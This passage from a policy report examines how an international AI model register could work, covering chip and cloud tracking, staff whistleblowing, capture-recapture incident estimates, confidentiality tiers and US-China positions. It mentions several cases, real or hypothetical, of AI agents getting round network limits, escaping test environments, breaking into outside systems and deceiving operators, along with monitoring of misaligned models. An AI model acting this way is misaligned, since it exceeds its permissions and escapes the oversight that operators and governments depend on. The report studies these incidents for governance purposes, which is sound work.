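A developer can also rent chips, in which case the chip registry would list only the cloud company. Governments could close this gap by making cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. Before renting out thousands of chips, the company would confirm the customer's identity and owners, and would report any job above a set size. In 2024, before President Trump revoked the executive order on AI reporting, Belfield wrote that American companies had to tell the government about large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers.

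A customer check works best on a customer who uses a single supplier. Suppose cloud companies had to report any job using more than 20,000 chips. Larch's developer could rent 12,000 chips from each of three companies, and none would have to report the job. To catch this, someone would have to add up the developer's orders across suppliers and any shell companies it used, so each supplier would have to report smaller jobs too.

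Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need land, cooling equipment and a connection to the power grid. Epoch AI tracks some of them through satellite pictures and building permits. Belfield gives the example of an Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station, designed for 960 megawatts. The table shows the estimated power needs of some training runs, assuming four months per run, the same chip speed as before and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

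| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Larch, at 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, on one site | 35,000 | 49 megawatts |
| Larch, spread evenly over ten sites | 3,500 at each | 5 megawatts at each |
| A model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 2,400 | 3.4 megawatts |
| A distilled model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |

Larch would need only about a twentieth of the power of the Amazon campus. A satellite could help to find the campus, and an electricity company could confirm that it was in use, but neither could show whether Larch was being trained there. Satellite and energy evidence is therefore good for finding an undeclared data centre but much less useful for finding an undeclared model in a known one.

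### Training that leaves little trace

The physical methods work best on the largest training runs. Belfield estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030 and would need about five gigawatts, roughly as much as a city of a million people uses. A run of that size would be hard to hide. But a model at the EU's threshold needs less than a thousandth as much power, and a company could train it in an ordinary commercial data centre.

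Even a larger training run looks small when it is spread over several sites. The chips at each site train on part of the data and exchange updates over the network. This can be slower or less efficient, but a developer who wanted to avoid attention might accept that. Belfield acknowledges that advances in distributed training, or much better algorithms, would weaken the case for the whole scheme.

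Distillation is harder to detect, because most of the computing went into training the larger model that the small one learns from. If the small model's developer is an outside customer, the best evidence is in the larger model's usage records, which might show millions of queries from one account. A careful customer could hide this pattern by spreading the queries across many accounts. When a company distils its own model, no one else has such a record.

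More audits wouldn't solve this problem, since the auditors would still be looking for large collections of chips. Lowering the reporting threshold would catch more training runs, but a great many of them would be harmless. A registry with access to chip and cloud records could plausibly find most very large training runs, but not every dangerous model.

### Employees who can talk

Someone who worked on a secret model can reveal it, however little computing power was used to train it. Employees also know when a company has left a failed test out of its entry. The EU has a confidential reporting tool for employees. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the federal government or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

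Evaluators also depend on employees, even when they work in the same building. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

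Some employees may not want to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

OpenAI says the three broke its trust. It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

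The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI had given the reason only orally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they were at the time. They add that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with other organisations and kept managers informed.

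Wang's case had less to do with outsiders. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and later asked IT staff to remove the access, but they didn't. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information for a news article about the monitoring of OpenAI's models. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

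Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and a serious breach could justify firing even someone whose job was to work with auditors. But whichever account is right, the dispute may leave other employees unsure which conversations could get them fired. They would then probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out.

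Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A registry could make such rules a condition of every audit. Before the auditors arrived, the developer would give its staff written rules on what they could discuss and promise not to punish anyone who followed them. Staff would also need a way to speak to the auditors without a manager present. The rules would also protect the company, which could point to the specific one an employee had broken.

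### Estimating how many incidents are missing

No inspector can find every unreported AI incident, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. This is the capture-recapture method:

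N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

For incidents, N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number that appear on both. Suppose AI developers report 300 incidents in a year, and hospitals, banks and other users report 200. If 60 incidents are on both lists, the developers reported 30% of the incidents that users did (60 of 200). If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 300 reports represent 30% of the total:

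N ≈ 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

Together, the lists contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions held, the estimate could be off by chance, and a reasonable range for the total would be roughly 800 to 1,200.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists that both rely on the news violate this assumption. In the table, the true number of incidents is again 1,000, but only 400 reach the news. In the right-hand column, both lists draw all their entries from those 400.

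| | Independent lists | Both lists from the news |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First list | 300 | 300 |
| Second list | 200 | 200 |
| On both lists | 60 | 150 |
| Different incidents recorded | 440 | 350 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 400 |

The first news-based list has 300 of the 400 incidents in the news, or three-quarters, so it probably also has about three-quarters of the 200 on the second list, or 150. The formula then gives 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which correctly estimates how many incidents reached the news but is far too low for the total. Comparing the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database would also underestimate the total, because both depend heavily on press reports.

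Mistakes in matching reports have the opposite effect. If officials missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents because dates or model names were missing, they would count 40 and estimate a total of 1,500. A registration number for the underlying model would therefore improve the estimate as well as the individual reports. The lists also need to cover the same period and the same kinds of incident. If developers reported only failed tests and users reported only failures in products, the lists would hardly overlap, and the formula would give a very large and meaningless total.

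A third list, perhaps from insurance claims, would let statisticians check whether the first two overlap more than independent lists would. But adding lists cannot account for failures that nobody notices. An agent that successfully deceived its operators would have no chance of appearing on any list, so even a good estimate covers only incidents that somebody could have reported.

### Whether an unchecked register is worth having

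Most of these checks are still proposals or small pilots, so a register that opened in 2027 would consist mostly of what developers chose to declare. Its supporters can argue that this would still give governments someone to contact, and that even a false declaration can be useful because it gives others a specific claim to disprove. Once Larch's developer has declared 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, an employee or a cloud company with different figures can show that the entry is wrong.

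McKernon and colleagues saw that their own proposal risked giving false assurance. A hospital might read "no serious risk found" in a government register and assume that the government had tested the model.

This objection is convincing for claims about safety, but much less so for a developer's name, contact details and release dates. Customers and officials can check those easily, and few people would take an address as evidence that a model is safe. The better course is to start the register with those facts and label every other field to show how far anyone has checked it. Larch's training compute might be labelled "matches the cloud company's records", and its test results "declared by the developer; nobody has repeated the tests".

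Totals need the same treatment. An annual report that lists 440 incidents should also give the estimated total of 1,000, with its range and assumptions. Governments might dislike publishing a figure that shows how many incidents they missed, but a reader who saw only the 440 would think the count was complete.

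## Sharing data that companies and governments want kept secret

Nobody can check a developer's registry entry without seeing the records behind it, and some of those records would cause harm if the wrong people obtained them. How serious the harm would be, and how long it would last, depends on what the records contain.

### What disclosure would do

| Content | Effect of disclosure | Who would suffer | For how long |
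|---|---|---|---|
| Model design, training data, computing plans | Rivals could copy the work | The developer | Months or a few years, until rivals catch up |
| Unfixed weaknesses, data-centre locations, names of staff with access to the weights | Thieves and saboteurs would know where to start | Users, other firms with the same software, the staff | Until somebody fixes the weakness or the staff change jobs |
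| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Criminals would learn which model to misuse, and perhaps how | The public | As long as people can run the model, which for open weights may be for ever |
| Details of patients and users | Strangers could read about their health or private lives | Those people | Possibly for life |
| Admissions of fault | Lawyers could use them as evidence | The company that made them | Until the time limit for suing has passed |

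McKernon and colleagues identify most of the commercial and security risks in the table. They add that publishing models' capabilities could encourage developers to race for the next milestone and weaken safety features in the process.

Training compute often determines who has to register, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives it as an example of commercially sensitive information. Outsiders can already estimate a released model's compute, so secrecy protects little more than the exact figure. Disclosing a planned training run is more sensitive, because rivals would learn months in advance how large the next model will be.

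Liability differs from the other categories because disclosure may help the people who were harmed. Suppose the logistics firm in the Larch example reports that it had switched off a safety check before the hospital's medicines went missing. Patients could use this admission to claim compensation. The firm may well owe them this money, so avoiding the loss is a poor reason to keep the report secret. However, the risk of such claims gives the firm a reason not to write the report at all.

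A single report might name patients and also describe a flaw in software that other hospitals still use. A register should therefore set the level of secrecy for each field, because keeping the whole report secret would prevent it from warning those hospitals about the flaw.

### What authorities may send abroad

The EU's AI Act allows some sharing. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", including trade secrets and source code. They may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". The Commission could send Larch's file to a Japanese regulator once the EU and Japan had such an arrangement. The provision doesn't mention international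 organisations, so sharing with a new UN body would probably require an amendment or a separate agreement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign countries and international organisations.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of internal risk from the California Public Records Act, and sets out no way to share either with a foreign regulator. Its rule for published documents is more useful to an international register. Developers may redact trade secrets or security details, but they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

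American export controls can apply even when no file leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an export includes "releasing or otherwise transferring" controlled technology to "a foreign person in the United States". A developer might therefore need a licence to let a Brazilian inspector read a controlled design document in Virginia. A release date or a test score would rarely count as controlled technology, but details of chip design could. The regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a developer may be freer to post a document online than to show it in confidence to one foreign official.

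China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies "without the approval of the competent authorities". Companies must also pass a government security assessment before exporting "important data", a category that officials can interpret broadly. Under separate rules from 2021, a company that learns of a software weakness in its own product has two days to report it to the industry ministry, and nobody may give an unpublished weakness to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's agent found such a weakness in an American hospital's software, the laboratory could warn the maker but not an international register.

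These laws leave states free to exchange developers' names, model versions and public warnings. A register could open with this information while governments negotiate over the rest.

### Different readers, different fields

Tiered access lets a register publish part of an entry and restrict the rest. Larch's record might look like this:

| Subject | Public | National regulators | A few cleared reviewers |
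|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, version, release date, identifier | The same, plus an emergency contact | The same |
| Training compute | "10^26 to 10^27 FLOP" | 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | Invoices and usage records |
| Cybersecurity test | Name of the test and its date | Scores, setup and safeguards | Tasks and transcripts |
| April's failed test | "The model got around a network limit; staff stopped it" | Cause and repair | Full logs |
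| November's missing medicines | What failed and how to avoid it | The firms involved and the harm to patients | Medical details without names |

McKernon and colleagues would start with a much less open register, which only approved officials could access. The public could check only whether a model was on it. They expect this kind of register to be quicker to set up, with fewer legal questions and less resistance from developers. They are probably right, but a second hospital could then look up Larch in December and find no warning.

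The developer should not decide what is secret. It could propose a secrecy level for each field and give its reasons, as California requires for redactions, and the registrar could accept or refuse the proposal.

METR, the research group that examined the Hugging Face breach, already sorts information by sensitivity. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Restricting access this tightly is easier for a small organisation than for one with dozens of member states, each with its own officials to clear. An international register would have to limit its most sensitive data to very few people.

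### Delayed release and the cryptography findings

Most commercial secrets lose their value over time, so a register could give each restricted field an expiry date. Larch's exact training compute might become public two years after release unless the developer showed why it should stay secret. Details of an ordinary software weakness could become public when a fix is available, or after a set period if the maker does nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such weaknesses, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix.

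On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ninety days would not have been enough to fix them, because the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and no single maker can repair them. Users have to move to newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, that rest on different mathematics. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but hospitals and small governments will probably take longer.

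The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Withholding the methods was clearly right, since a published attack would work against anyone still using the affected cryptography. But people in every country rely on that cryptography, and the statement mentions early warning to only one government. The findings may not stay secret for long. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

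According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the announcement also followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. An international register could have sent every member the same short notice at the same time, saying that some widely used cryptography is weaker than experts thought, that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, and that members should start moving to them. Even that notice would have helped attackers a little by suggesting where to look, but it would have contained nothing that the companies did not publish themselves that week.

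The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They say they reported "promptly", and outsiders have no way to check.

### Why totals can give away names

A register could also publish totals without naming the companies. This works badly when there are few companies. Suppose three firms report how often their models escaped from a test environment in the past six months, and the register publishes only the total, 100. Each firm could subtract its own count to learn the combined count of the other two.

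| Firm | Its own figure | What it learns by subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | B and C had 40 between them |
| B | 38 | A and C had 62 between them |
| C | 2 | A and B had 98 between them |

Each firm learns the sum of the other two firms' figures. A learns that B and C had 40 escapes between them, so if C has told a newspaper that it had only two, A knows that B had exactly 38. B learns that A and C had 62 between them. Even without the newspaper report, if B knows that C is tiny, it can guess that nearly all of the 62 were A's. A's true figure is 60.

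Statistical offices have a test for this, the p-percent rule. They withhold a total T if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest too closely:

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

Here x1 and x2 are the largest and second-largest figures, and p is the margin of error the office wants to preserve. If p is 10, the left side is 100 − 60 − 38 = 2 and the right side is 6, so the office would not publish.

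A world total would be safer, because each of the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above the EU's compute threshold could learn only the sum of the other 11 developers' figures. But readers will want the total by country, and where a country has one developer, the national total is that developer's figure. Changes in the total over time can also reveal a developer's figure. If a new firm joins and the total rises from 100 to 125 while the other firms' figures stay the same, the new firm's figure is 25.

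Rounding makes individual figures harder to infer, but it can also hide real changes. If the register rounded to the nearest 50, a published 100 could mean anything from 75 to 125, and B could tell only that A and C's combined total was between 37 and 87. But a rise from 80 to 120 would not show up in the register, because both round to 100.

METR faced the problem of small numbers in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to avoid comparing the companies, and a company could leave without METR announcing it. Those terms probably made it easier to recruit four rivals. But readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out, so a compulsory register should not let companies leave unannounced.

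### Who would hold the secrets

The firms can compute a simple total without trusting anyone with their figures. A picks a secret random number, say 500, adds its own figure of 60 and passes 560 to B. B adds 38 and passes 598 to C. C adds 2 and returns 600 to A, which subtracts 500 to get the total of 100. No firm sees another's figure, though A and C could work out B's by comparing the number A sent with the number C received. Once the total is published, anyone who knows some of the figures can subtract them to find the sum of the rest. The method also can't detect a false figure.

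Anything more complicated than a total requires a person to read the files, and companies will care who employs that person. A regulator can fine them, and a rival's home government may favour the rival. An international organisation such as the UN would be a neutral holder with a legal advantage. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, documents that the UN holds "shall be inviolable wherever located". California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but could not have forced the UN to hand over any copy it held. This protection should reassure companies, but it would also keep an injured patient's lawyer from getting the UN's copy, so courts must still be able to obtain the company's own.

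### Reading rooms and what reviewers may report

Some evidence is too sensitive to copy. Reviewers can read it in a secure room, either on the company's premises or on an isolated computer, and take out only their conclusions. How useful this is depends on whether they see anything that changes their minds and whether they are allowed to say so.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a shortened version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's reviewers received the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think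 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from that one document, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even a rarely used veto can bias the published record, because the public may never hear of a blocked review.

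The terms were better by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive internal data but could still redact what they wrote. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A register should require at least that much disclosure from every confidential review.

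METR published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing passages could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish material did not justify keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

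Byrne has the better argument. White's letter explains why rivals should not see the passages, but not why a few members of parliament should not read them. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, but neither letter proposes a reading room, which would be less risky than emailing a copy.

Even if reviewers see everything, the public still has to rely on their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Cotra values outside evaluators but doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. The objection is much weaker for simple facts. A reviewer who reads Larch's invoices can confirm the figure of 100 million chip-hours, and a second reviewer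 would get the same number. Whether Larch's monitoring is good enough is a matter of opinion, so the register should make as much of the evidence about it public as possible.

### Protecting companies that report

Keeping reports confidential doesn't help a company that mainly fears the regulator reading them. A safe harbour addresses that fear by limiting how the regulator may use a prompt and candid report. Aviation authorities offer pilots a similar arrangement. The trial programme that GovAI recommends for AI incidents would have to settle several practical questions.

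A company should be protected only if it reports by the deadline and keeps its records. Under a narrow rule, the regulator could not use the report itself as evidence, but injured people could still sue. A company that lied or deliberately caused the harm would lose the protection. Employees who contributed to the report would need separate protection, because a promise not to fine the company doesn't stop it from firing them.

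A safe harbour is harder to maintain when reports are shared across borders. Suppose Larch's developer reports April's failure to the EU under a safe harbour, and the EU passes the report to another country. Unless the EU and that country have agreed otherwise, the safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors there. Every state that receives a report would have to honour the promise under which the company filed it, or the company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. Removing the company's name is a weak substitute because the details of an incident can still narrow down who filed the report. Only a handful of developers could have filed a report about hundreds of agents breaking into a well-known host of open-weight models.

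### One store or many

A register that held all this would attract thieves. METR (2026) reported two attacks in a security update, though it holds secrets from far fewer companies than an international register would. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counted both events as near misses and spent more on security.

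How the files are distributed matters as much as how well they are secured. Suppose ten states take part, and each government's store has a 5% chance of a serious theft each year, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | What one theft would expose |
|---|---|---|
| One central store | 5% | Everything |
| Each state keeps its own developers' files | 40% | One state's files |
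| Every state gets a full copy | 40% | Everything |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95^10. Giving every state a full copy is the worst choice, though states may find it the fairest. The other two options would have the same average loss if the files were equally valuable, but they aren't, because most frontier developers are in two countries. A central store would draw more determined attackers than the 5% allows for, but it could also have better security than a small state could afford.

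If all the records stay scattered, with the hospital's report in one country and Larch's test records in another, no official can connect them without knowing that both exist. The centre could therefore hold little more than an index of events, giving the model's identifier, the date, type and severity of each event, and whom to ask for the file. A thief who stole the index would get only contact details and some embarrassing information about past events. National authorities would keep the files, and nobody would send model weights, working attack code or patients' names to the centre.

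The index could also include a hash of each sealed file, the same kind of short code that can confirm a model's weights. The developer would first add random text to the file so that nobody could guess a short entry by trying every possibility. Years later, a reviewer could recompute the hash to confirm that the file had not changed since the developer registered it. If such an index had existed in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could have registered a hash of each finding when they wrote it up, and later shown how long they took to warn the government.

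## Sovereignty and the positions of the major powers

An international registry would stay empty unless governments filed reports with it or made their companies file. An international body could require them to do so only if states gave it that power, usually by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote.

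The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. At the Council's September meeting, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation explains that this reasoning would bring frontier AI within the Council's purview. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and most frontier developers are under the jurisdiction of one or the other. Other countries could open a register without the two powers, but could not make either supply information.

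### One model under three legal systems

Suppose Larch's developer is an American company that trained the model in the United States and runs it on servers in Ireland, and that the logistics firm and the hospital are in Kenya. Under international law, a state can usually make rules for its own companies, for anything that happens on its territory, and often for conduct abroad that causes serious harm at home. All three countries could therefore claim authority over part of the November incident. Enforcement is harder, because no state may search an office or seize a server in another country without that country's permission.

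| Country | Its claim | What it could do | What it could not reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (training) | The developer is American | Demand the developer's files, stop a release | The logistics firm's records |
| Ireland (hosting) | The servers are there | Search the servers or shut them down | Training records in the United States |
| Kenya (use) | The harm happened there | Make the logistics firm report, or stop it using Larch | The developer's logs and test results |

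The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Geneva Dialogue that AI's global supply chains make it difficult to tell which law applies and who is responsible for harm, according to the UN transcript. In this example, though, Kenya could apply its own law. It lacks the developer's evidence, and the American authorities could refuse to help or take months to do so.

EU law reduces this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who answers to regulators there. A country can also ban the sale of unregistered models. The EU used control over its own market to make American developers notify the European Commission of their largest models, without a treaty with the United States. Small countries have much less of this power because a developer could leave their markets, so they would do better to set the same condition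 together.

Export controls on chips can add another government's rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese developer that wanted to rent such chips in Malaysia would have to consider Chinese, Malaysian and American rules. A registry entry should therefore name the countries where the developer is based, where it trained the model and where the model runs, but needn't give a data centre's address.

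### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that he repeated the warning on social media but added that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI. He had taken much the same position at a Council meeting in 2025, when he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

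President Trump went further in his speech to the General Assembly that week, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). His main reason is the race with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

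Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Some people who want to slow AI down also fear a Chinese lead. In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that such a lead would gravely endanger the world.

The American objection is to what a list of models might lead to, not to the list itself. Entering Larch's name and training compute would take its developer a few hours. But supporters of registration have given Washington some grounds to worry that it would be a first step towards international licensing. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing, and Singapore's Prime Minister wants a global watchdog that gradually tightens its requirements. Founding members could answer part of this objection by agreeing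 that the register may not license or ban models, and that any new power needs every member's consent.

The US administration objects to other governments having a say over frontier AI, but not to government control in general, since it regularly holds back frontier models, according to the advocacy group ARI. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so the prospects for Britain's Manchester Compact are poor.

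### China's position

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the September meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation and asked countries to "attach equal importance to development and security". When the UN launched the Global Dialogue, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called it and the Scientific Panel a significant step forward (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Another Chinese envoy described the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI (China Daily, *Envoy*, 2026).

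China prefers the UN largely because it objects to small groups of countries writing the rules elsewhere. In 2023 its ambassador at the time accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. The next year, Fu told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024).

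The most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Beijing would probably suspect that a Western-run register of computing power would be used to plan the next round of export controls. Belfield's plan for tracking chips would justify that suspicion, because its last phase denies advanced chips to states that stay outside the oversight system.

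China gives up little by supporting the UN, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can demand data. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it would let its developers send test results to a UN office. Sending them might also require approval under China's Data Security Law.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China invited any willing state to take part and presented the organisation as a response to calls from developing countries. Its stated purposes were to develop AI jointly, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. They did not include an inventory of models. An organisation that coordinates standards could still agree on a common reporting form, but the US government would be very unlikely to let American developers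 submit it to an organisation based in Shanghai.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a website or app, and exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. China would therefore have its own record of some models that leave the country. Depending on the final wording, a developer might also need permission to send a model's design to a foreign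 registrar.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are exploring a system to warn each other about AI incidents, despite their positions at the UN. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

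Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the two countries would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may be mere branding, but if the rules ever depend on the term, one government could argue that an incident with an ordinary model doesn't qualify as "super intelligence".

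In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list this work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The table shows what was still undecided about the channel.

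| Question | What the governments had said | What they had not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A serious incident involving one country's models | Which kinds of event, and how severe |
| Who operates the channel? | One government alerts the other | Which office, and who answers at night |
| How soon must an alert go out? | Swiftly, according to Bessent | Any number of hours |
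| What must it contain? | Nothing specific | Whether to name the model, the company and the victim |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the other government may ask questions or tell anyone else |

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview includes no new rules for the incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

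According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A direct line also works only if somebody answers it. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

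In an interview, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said that an alert system is easily within reach but doubted that the governments would use it well. The system doesn't include companies, although they usually learn of incidents first. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the White House could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had traced the breach to its own tests and told the US government. The system therefore depends on each country requiring its companies to report incidents to the government.

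The channel also leaves out other countries. For example, it would not have obliged the United States to tell Australia that an OpenAI model had got into Australian health statistics in June 2026.

### Why rivals might share warnings but not an inventory

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system only requires the two countries to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. The country that sends a warning also benefits, because its rival is less likely to retaliate for an accident.

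Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese network by mistake. If the United States says nothing, China has an 80% chance of tracing the intrusion and, if it does, a 25% chance of treating it as an attack and retaliating. The risk of retaliation is therefore 20% (0.8 × 0.25). A prompt warning tells China who was responsible but lowers that risk to 5%, so the United States should send it. If China had only a 10% chance of tracing the intrusion, silence would carry a risk of 2.5% and become the safer choice. These figures are invented, but they suggest that governments would mostly use the channel to report incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

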